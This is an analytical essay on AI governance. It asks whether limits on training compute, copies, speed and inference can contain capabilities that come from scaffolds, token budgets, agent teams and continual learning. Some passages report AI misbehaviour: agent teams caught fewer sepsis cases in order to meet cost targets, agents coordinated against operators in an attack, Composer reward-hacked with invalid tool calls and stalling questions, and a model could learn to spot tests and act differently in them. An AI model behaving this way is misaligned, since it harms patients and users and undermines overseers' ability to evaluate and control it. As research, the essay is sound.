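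The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scores on most of the tests fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

AISI has found larger gains in tests of hacking ability. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours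 to 14.

Some programming tests now use far larger budgets. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 checks. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. One attempt at a larger program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other programming tests stop at $1 to $10 a task, too little for work on this scale. The original programs are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, but Epoch AI found that models also succeeded on programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

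Some of the apparent gain from a larger token budget comes only from letting the model finish the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on a larger one. AISI's data fit this distinction. An agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a week-long task may therefore already have the ability to complete it.

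This helps those who want to regulate models. If spending more money is enough to bring out a model's capabilities, testers can spend it and measure them. A better scaffold that nobody has invented yet is a harder problem, because testers can't measure its effect however much they spend.

### Experiments that change the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting. Another made the model write a complete plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all running the same model. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points on the harder questions, but by only 3 on the easier ones.

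The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting them as failures cuts it to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made a planning scaffold more useful than usual. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the same questions.

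Other comparisons found smaller effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on a programming test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Anthropic's product beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's product beat a METR scaffold that compares several possible actions before each step in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Anthropic's product barely changed the result.

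Scaffolds may affect cost more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, while the share of tasks a given model solved differed by no more than 8 percentage points. A scaffold that made a dangerous task 40 times cheaper would still matter to a regulator, because many more people could afford it.

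These experiments mostly compare one competent scaffold with another. They provide little evidence about the gap between M with a scaffold and M without one, which is enormous for any task that requires action. They also can't show what a large team could achieve by spending a year on a scaffold for one dangerous purpose.

Routing, which sends each question to the most suitable model, gives the largest figures. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 models and 16 tests. Routing cut errors by 54% compared with the best single model, at the same cost, and allowing repeated runs as well raised the reduction to 82%. If the best model got 20% of questions wrong, those reductions would leave 9.2% and 3.6%. But the comparison uses an ideal router that knows which model will do best, while a real router has to guess. Any gain from real routing would not show up in a test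 of a single model's weights.

### Trading inference for training

Legal thresholds based on training compute rest on the assumption that AI becomes more capable through larger-scale pre-training. Caputo explains that this assumption suited regulators because they could identify the few companies to watch, roughly predict what those companies' next models would do, and leave everyone else alone. If capability gains come from running models instead, more companies can reach the frontier, and watching only a few no longer works. Caputo proposes that regulators also monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms.

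*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference would therefore gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform like a model trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. That is far above every threshold now in law, although the compute actually used to train the model would be exactly at MIRI's limit.

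Ord acknowledged that many techniques reach a plateau that extra inference cannot get past, but pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025) is more cautious. It estimates that ten times more inference is worth between 3 and 10 times more pre-training, with the benefit often levelling off after a few tenfold increases. The first version described inference as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but the revision says only that inference complicates it.

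Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the idea against public test results. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla says that replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 10¹·⁴, or 25, times more inference, though those two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Ord's rule gives about 27. These estimates are close, and the main disagreement is over how far inference can keep replacing training.

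Ruiloba Portilla thinks that adding capability after training stops working fairly soon. Returns diminished in every half-year of data, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. The analysis therefore casts doubt on the jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. But it compares different companies' models, often using estimates of training compute, and it leaves out repeated attempts, which are among the most natural ways to use a huge budget. It also came from a fellowship run by MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on training limits. Even on this evidence, anyone who can pay for 14 to 27 times as many tokens can match the effect of a tenfold increase in training, at least on some tasks.

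Training still clearly matters. In one of AISI's hacking tests, models given the same budget of 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 of 32 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026.

### Where the gains stop

In AISI's tests, success rates rise by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so gains continue but become increasingly expensive. Going from 50 million tokens to 50 billion takes about ten doublings and, at the same price per token, would raise the cost of an attempt from $10 to $10,000. A company could afford that for an important task, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

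On some tests, extra tokens soon stop helping. All six models reached their limit on HealthBench within the usual budget. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The models might have got further in a scaffold that pushed them towards different approaches. A plateau in scores therefore shows the limit of M in that scaffold, which may be lower than the limit of M.

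Gains tend to be largest when something can check the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, letting them resubmit answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they didn't. The same feedback made no clear difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, perhaps because a model that can run code can check much of its own work.

A checker also rewards only what it measures. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of open-source software review AI-written changes to their projects. They would have rejected many changes that passed the automatic tests.

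The dangerous skills in the ban proposals vary in how easily an agent can check its results. A hacking agent can tell whether it has got into a computer, and an agent trying to acquire money can read its bank balance. An agent trying to persuade an official gets slower and less reliable feedback, and an agent can't repeatedly try to overthrow a government. Extra inference should therefore help more with the precursor skills than with the catastrophe itself, though an agent may be able to break a large plan into parts that it can check.

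### What training absorbs

Developers often turn a gain from inference into a gain from training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead. The combination chose better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle for 40 days.

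The final network played at a rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same weights reached 5,185, and the gain came entirely from extra inference. Under the standard rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so the example may overstate how much extra inference can add in most other work.

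Something similar seems to be happening with language models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from splitting their budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did slightly worse with ten attempts than with a single long run. Yet newer models gain more from long runs. AISI reports that one model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when it was given 20 times the tokens. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

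Absorption, in which a scaffold's abilities are trained into a model's weights, helps a law on models because it requires a training run that inspectors can count. But it also makes tests with a small budget less informative each year. And it doesn't help regulate M if M already exists, since anyone who has the weights can put them in a better scaffold.

Falling prices add to the problem. In reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is a 73-fold drop per year, with a very wide range. At that rate, a $10,000 task would cost about $137 a year later. Part of the drop comes from switching to newer models, so the cost of getting the same work out of M would fall more slowly.

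### What a one-time test can establish

One success in a realistic trial is enough to prove that a model is dangerous. A failure doesn't prove that it is safe, because the model might succeed with different tools, a different scaffold or a larger token budget. If its score was still rising when the tokens ran out, the test gives only a lower bound on its capability. Under a ban that relies on a single test of the weights, regulators can therefore justify prohibiting a model much more easily than clearing it.

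Testers can narrow the gap by reporting how the score changes with the budget, as Brown recommends in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which means raising the limit until further increases no longer let a model do harder tasks. Using several scaffolds built by different teams would also help.

The law could then add a margin for what the test missed. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer" and would trigger protective measures before a model reaches the level that officials consider dangerous. Suppose that level is a score of 60% on some test, and M gains 5 points each time its budget doubles. A determined user might spend 32 times as much as the testers, which is five doublings and would add 25 points. Better scaffolds might add another 15 points, the larger of the differences that Epoch AI reports. The legal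 limit in the test should then be 20%. If the allowance for scaffolds were instead 28 points, the largest gap in Starace's experiment, the limit should be 7%.

A limit on training compute needs a margin too. Suppose lawmakers want to prevent what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do with ordinary inference compute, and they expect some users to use 100 times more. Ord's rule then implies dividing the limit by 10¹·⁴, which gives about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of MIRI's 10²⁴. Both calculations assume that gains continue smoothly, and neither can allow for another invention as useful as step-by-step reasoning. Ansari concludes that training thresholds still work as a first screen but can't be the only form of regulation, which seems right for models near the limit.

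### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would vary both training compute and inference compute. Four models with the same design and the same kind of data would be trained with 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and independent teams would build the best scaffolds they could for each one. Testers would set tasks that could not have appeared in the training data, some that could be checked automatically and some that only experts could judge. They would raise inference compute in stages from the ordinary level to 10,000 times that level.

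The most important comparison is between the 10²⁴ model with every advantage and the 10²⁶ model at ordinary cost. If the smaller model levels off far below the larger one, training sets a ceiling on capability, and a ban on large training runs can rely on it. If the smaller model catches up, MIRI's limit would permit the abilities it is meant to prevent. Somebody should also store the four sets of weights securely and retest them every year with the latest scaffolds, to measure how much a one-time test misses.

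A government could afford this. If an ordinary attempt costs $1, an attempt at the highest budget costs $10,000, and five attempts at each of 20 tasks by all four models would cost $4 million. Training the largest model costs about $100 million, but a big developer may already have a suitable set of models. The result could well differ between tasks. If the smaller model caught up at hacking but not at long projects without a checker, a limit on training would still limit capability on those projects, but lawmakers would need rules on systems to deal with hacking.

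## Whether speed and numbers can add up to superintelligence

The experiments on scaffolds and token budgets mostly tested one agent at a time. A company can also run M on faster chips, or run 10,000 copies of M together. Neither change makes any single copy smarter, so a ban on superintelligence has to specify whether enough speed or enough copies can count as superintelligence.

### Bostrom's three forms

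In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind but much cleverer, and can do mental work that people in practice can't. Bostrom compared the gap between a quality superintelligence and people to the gap between people and other animals.

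The three forms suit different tasks. A collective, for example, does best on work that it can divide into parts and do in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom called this a difference in "direct reach". But Bostrom thought all three had the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. Ten thousand researchers of ordinary ability who never slept, for instance, might design a qualitatively better mind.

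If Bostrom is right, a ban that covered only quality superintelligence would leave open two routes to it, through speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. Supporters of a narrower ban can reply that moving from either one to quality superintelligence would take time and would probably involve AI research and a large training run, which governments can forbid separately. This reply fails if the collective finds a training method that needs so little computing power that it can be hidden.

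The guide argues that speed is generally more useful than numbers. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

An ordinary test can miss both speed and numbers. Suppose M and an experienced engineer sit the same exam and each gets 70% of the questions right. M looks no better than the engineer, even if it finished in five minutes and the engineer took all day. The score also doesn't reflect how many copies of M its owner can afford to run. Testers could correct for this by setting a deadline and letting the AI side use as many copies as a given budget buys. They would then have to decide who competes on the human side. Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence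 is hard to meet, because it requires outperforming the thinking systems that exist today, which include large companies and whole fields of science.

### What 10,000 copies could do in theory

If a job would take one copy 10,000 hours, 10,000 copies can finish it in an hour only if they can work on every part of it at the same time. Usually some steps have to wait for others, as when nobody can check a proof until it is written. Amdahl's law gives the group's speed relative to one copy as 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N), where s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and N is the number of copies.

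If a job would take one copy 10,000 hours and 5% of the work has to be done in sequence, 10,000 copies would finish it in about 501 hours, a speed-up of about 20 times. The sequential part takes 500 of those hours. If only 0.1% of the work is sequential, the copies would finish in about 11 hours, a speed-up of about 909 times.

| Share of work in sequence | Speed-up with 100 copies | With 10,000 copies | With 1 million copies |
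|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 999 |
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 5%, the first 100 copies bring most of the benefit and the next 999,900 add little. Faster copies do better because they shorten the sequential steps too. The formula leaves out the time copies spend reading each other's messages, so real groups do worse than the table shows.

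Numbers help more with a problem that needs one lucky idea. If each attempt succeeds once in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, a group of copies that makes 10,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%, chance of at least one success. A tester who gave one copy 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no success.

Even a good checker may not reliably pick out the right answers from this many attempts. The 10,000 attempts produce about ten right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. If a checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, it passes about ten wrong answers along with the ten right ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

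Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, because they have the same weights. Suppose that nine problems in ten need an idea that no copy of M will ever have, and that each copy has a 1% chance of solving the tenth. A single attempt still succeeds once in 1,000 on average, as before, but 10,000 copies now solve only one problem in ten. The average score for single attempts is the same in both cases, so a tester can't work out what the group can do from that score alone.

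### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the largest public example of copies working together. It used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, which comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. That total is a rough ceiling because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run.

Measured in tokens, each agent was roughly five times as fast as a person. The agents wrote 13 million tokens each, at about 41 a second, while Epoch AI's figure for human thought is 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or about 8 a second. One person would need about 2,200 working years to think through all 130 billion tokens. Epoch AI's correction for GPT-5's heavier use of tokens would cut this to between 65 and 650 years. That range is only a guide, because OpenAI used a newer model on a very different task.

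The agents mostly worked apart, sending 2.7 million messages in total, an average of about 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes. The work was easier to divide because some versions of the problem are solved by proving that fluid motion stays smooth and others by disproving it. The answer was also unusually easy to check. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, to translate the finished argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. That took another 17 hours.

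It is hard to judge how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody ran a smaller group on the same problem. The model was also new, and OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A much smaller group of nearly 100 agents had already used the model to produce a major result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They proved that the equations can break down with no outside force. This took about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

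The agents also built on a strategy that people had devised. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says the solution closely follows an approach suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had learned to build a breakdown out of an infinite series of layers, each well behaved by itself. The combined layers needed an outside force that was not smooth, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI contributed a way past that obstacle, which is a great achievement but a smaller one than inventing the whole approach.

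Credit for the result is disputed. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called their work "a remarkable achievement" and wrote that outside events had made them publish far earlier than planned. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about this work, and that the pair solved that version of the Euler problem first. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's work with its models. OpenAI denies seeing any of that work before publication. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's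 use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

The dispute bears on how much of the result came from the 10,000 agents, because a company can learn where to spend its money from a rumour that somebody has solved a problem. Tao reported in November that Buckmaster and Alpöge had since proved, with a lot of help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. That is a stronger result than OpenAI's, because zero force is the simplest case of a smooth force. Two people working with AI tools therefore went further than OpenAI's collective, though they had ten more weeks and could read OpenAI's proof.

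The run falls short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which has to excel across many very general fields. But it shows that a company can put centuries of work into one problem in less than four days.

### Experiments on teams of agents

Smaller experiments show more clearly what adding agents does. Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent divides a question among several others, which search the web at the same time and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split the list among its agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Simon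 Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that such systems were worthwhile, quotes Anthropic as saying that running three to five agents in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90%.

Much of that gain came from using more tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the number of tokens the older model could use did, though doubling is a small increase compared with running 10,000 copies.

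*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same total amount of computation for each. The comparison covered six tests and used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations. One kind of team had a manager, another debated as equals, a third did both, and in the fourth the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for whichever kind of team did best.

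| Test | Single agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Manager |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Equals |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Equals |
| Computer tasks done by typed command | 34.4% | 35.0% | Separate |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Manager and equals |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Manager and equals |

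Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, but crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory. Agents working separately did worst at planning, succeeding 17% of the time, 70% less often than a single agent.

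The number of agents had no significant effect by itself. Teams tended to do better than a single agent when that agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and worse when it succeeded more often. This pattern held in 15 of 16 later combinations of model and test. It fits the calculation about lucky ideas, since extra attempts help most when one attempt usually fails. Mixing different models, which should reduce shared blind spots, helped little. Mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

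The results are much weaker evidence about 10,000 copies. The largest team had nine agents, and each trial used an average of 4,800 tokens, which would be less than half a token per agent in a group the size of OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had about 13 million each. Kim and colleagues tested whether to divide a fixed budget among more agents, while somebody trying to build a superintelligence would probably spend more as they added agents. Still, in the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns they take by about 3.3, so large groups need some way to limit how much their members talk.

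A later study of teams of agents building software applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that the tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and rose after that. Tokens per agent measure a team's efficiency, not how hard a problem it can solve. A government or a rich company might pay for an inefficient group of 10,000 agents if it solved a problem that eight couldn't.

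### Why a team of copies can behave differently from one copy

One advantage of digital minds listed in Bostrom's book is that copies could all have the same goals. Recent experiments suggest that shared goals are not enough to make a group behave as one copy would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, with every agent in a comparison running the same Claude model. It tested five models, usually about 30 times in each arrangement.

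In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients with sepsis, the fewest needed to reach 95%, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

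Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview, the smallest of the five models, and 12 to 17 points for the other four. Nobody could have predicted these differences by testing single agents, or even by testing teams on only one task.

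Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

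All the agents in these experiments cooperated on a task their developer had approved. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that large groups of agents can also coordinate against their operator's instructions.

### A fixed budget buys more copies each year

OpenAI has not published an exact cost for the Navier–Stokes run. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens they wrote on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned.

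That price will probably fall. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost $500,000 after one year, $38,000 after two and about $3,000 after three. Alternatively, $6.5 million would pay for 130,000 agents after one year and 1.7 million after two. The cost of running M itself would fall more slowly.

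Adding many more copies won't necessarily achieve much more. If 5% of a job has to be done in sequence, going from 10,000 copies to 1.7 million would save almost no time. The greater change is that more people could afford a group of 10,000. A law that relies on cost to keep large collectives rare might therefore work in 2026 but fail by 2029.

### Limits on copies, speed and total inference

A law limiting the number of copies would have to count only those working on a common task, because most copies of a popular model work on unrelated tasks. A chatbot company may be answering a million people at once. An operator can tell from its own software which copies are working together, but an outside inspector may not be able to. A limit would also delay projects more than prevent them. At best, 1,000 agents could do 880,000 agent-hours of work in 37 days, and 100 agents could do it in a year.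 The Euler result needed only about 100 agents.

Of these rules, only a limit on speed would lengthen the sequential part of the work. If each copy had been limited to 8 tokens a second, about the speed of human thought, OpenAI's run would have taken 19 days. But ordinary users like quick answers, and an operator could make up for slower copies by running more of them wherever the work could be done in parallel. Counting tokens would also become less useful if models learned to reason or communicate without writing text, which Kim and colleagues mention as a way to reduce the overhead of teamwork.

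A limit on the total inference compute used for one task would cover copies, speed and running time, so nobody could escape it by trading one for another. Such a limit could also be quite low. If OpenAI's model needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, writing 130 billion tokens took between 1.3 × 10²² and 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's treaty would allow more than ten times as much for a training run. The 16 chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored could do the same amount of computation in 10 to 57 days if fully used. In practice they would take much longer, because inference rarely keeps chips fully busy and the estimate leaves out the text that the agents read.

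| Limit | Effect on a run like OpenAI's | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies per task | Takes 37 days or more instead of 88 hours | Run for longer |
| 8 tokens a second per copy | Takes about 19 days | Run more copies |
| 10²² FLOP of inference per task | Stops it before the end | Present one task as several |

The main difficulty with limiting inference is deciding what counts as one task. A company could describe a single project as 50 unrelated ones, or buy computing from several suppliers under different names. It would be even harder to add up the computing used by agents with different owners. The limit would also catch harmless work, since a drug company might use as much computing to screen molecules as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes. Like a limit on training compute, it would become less effective as models improved.

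Testing teams directly would measure what a ban is about, but it is expensive. At $6.5 million a run, trying 20 tasks once each with 10,000 agents would cost $130 million. With 100 agents it would cost $1.3 million, so testers could run groups of 1, 10 and 100 on every task, see how quickly the results improve, and save the largest groups for a few tasks where the results are still improving. They would also need to try several ways of organising the team, because the results of Kim and colleagues depended so much on whether a team had a manager. Testers should measure behaviour as well as ability, because Srinivasan and colleagues found that a model can act acceptably alone and much worse in a team.

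Inference compute should probably trigger a review, and team tests should decide whether the project goes ahead. Anyone planning to spend more than a set amount on inference for one coordinated task would have to tell a regulator what the task was, how many copies they meant to run and how they would organise them. The regulator could approve a search for new medicines fairly quickly and demand a test before a large project in hacking or AI research. Existing laws use training compute in much the same way. Cloud companies could report their largest customers, as the UK bill proposes. The rule would do little about people running open weights on their own chips, especially once $3,000 buys what cost $6.5 million in 2026.

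### What would show that numbers can replace quality

A convincing experiment would use problems that a stronger model sometimes solves alone and a weaker model never does, however often one copy tries. Testers would give these problems to groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the weaker model, with a full token budget for every copy. If the groups solved some of the problems, and larger groups solved more, numbers would be making up for lower quality. If the results levelled off well below those of one copy of the stronger model, the weaker model would have limitations that more copies couldn't overcome.

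The experiment needs two controls. A single copy should get as many tokens as a whole group, to separate the effect of having more copies from the effect of using more tokens. Another group should work without exchanging messages, to show whether any gain comes from teamwork or just from making many attempts, some of which succeed by luck. As in the experiment on training and inference compute, some of the problems should have no automatic checker.

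OpenAI could do a version of this with Navier–Stokes by running 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra on the problem, with the stored copy of the internet from before the solution and without the hints that the newer model produced. It could then run 100 copies of the newer model for as long as they needed. If the older model succeeded, a limit on training couldn't by itself prevent such results, because people could get them by running more copies of a model they already had. If the older model failed and the 100 newer copies succeeded, lawmakers would have better reason to focus more on the model and less on how many copies are running.

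## Whether a system that keeps learning can be certified

A test of M, or of 10,000 copies of M, describes the system on the day of the test. If a regulator then certifies that the system lacks the abilities a ban forbids, but the system keeps learning in use, the certificate may soon be out of date.

### How systems learn after release

The simplest way for a deployed system to learn is to keep notes. A scaffold saves facts, corrections or revised instructions to a file and adds the relevant ones to M's input next time. M's weights stay the same, and the operator can undo a bad lesson by deleting the note. Some products already do this. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article, counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of learning from use. It predicts that routine changes to the weights will come more slowly, because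 companies need to be able to test and reverse them.

Periodic retraining changes the weights of a separate copy, which replaces the old version when it is ready. Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, retrains its Composer model as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, runs its tests, and releases the new version if nothing important has got worse.

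A model that learned continuously would have no separate releases. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The article says that this kind of learning has not reached the leading models at scale. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that today's language models are largely static.

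### How a certificate goes out of date

Saving notes doesn't change the hash of M's weights, so a certificate that names only the weights stays formally valid. But M's notes might now record which attacks worked on a bank's computers. Testing M with an empty memory would miss that, so testers would have to give M the kind of notes it could build up in months of use.

Frequent retraining leaves too little time for testing. One attempt at the MirrorCode programming test took 19 days, in which time Cursor could release 91 versions of its model, Composer. Cursor's tests mainly check that a new version hasn't become worse at its job, and Composer has still learned things nobody intended. Cursor used to discard training examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky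 edits by asking questions, since it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring.

If a system learns continuously, there may be no particular version to test. The Oxford article describes three hypothetical ways CodeBot could change without any attack. Security researchers might teach it to exploit software flaws during legitimate work. Honest users who object to its refusals might gradually teach it to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Experiments have found that even a narrow, deliberate update can have wide effects.

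In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained updates to several open models and stated in advance which questions each update should affect. They compared the old and new models' answers to multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Extra medical training for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its other answers. Because most of the questions weren't medical, only a third of the changed answers were to medical questions. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, which would have looked reassuring on its own, but 7.7% of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong.

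Another update taught the same model to file science and technology news under business. It also changed 21.8% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to sorting news. In the training examples, business was always option C, and the model had partly learned to choose C. After four different updates in a row, 19% of Qwen's answers and 41% of Llama's had changed on questions outside the subjects the updates were meant to affect.

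### Counting the compute used for learning

MIRI's draft treaty limits each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP. It would treat changes to M's weights as training, but not changes to its notes. Suppose M's daily updates take 10²⁰ FLOP, a little more than one H100 chip can perform in a day. M reaches the limit after 1,000 days if officials add the updates together, but never reaches it if they count each update as a separate run. No update would need permission, because each is 1% of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring.

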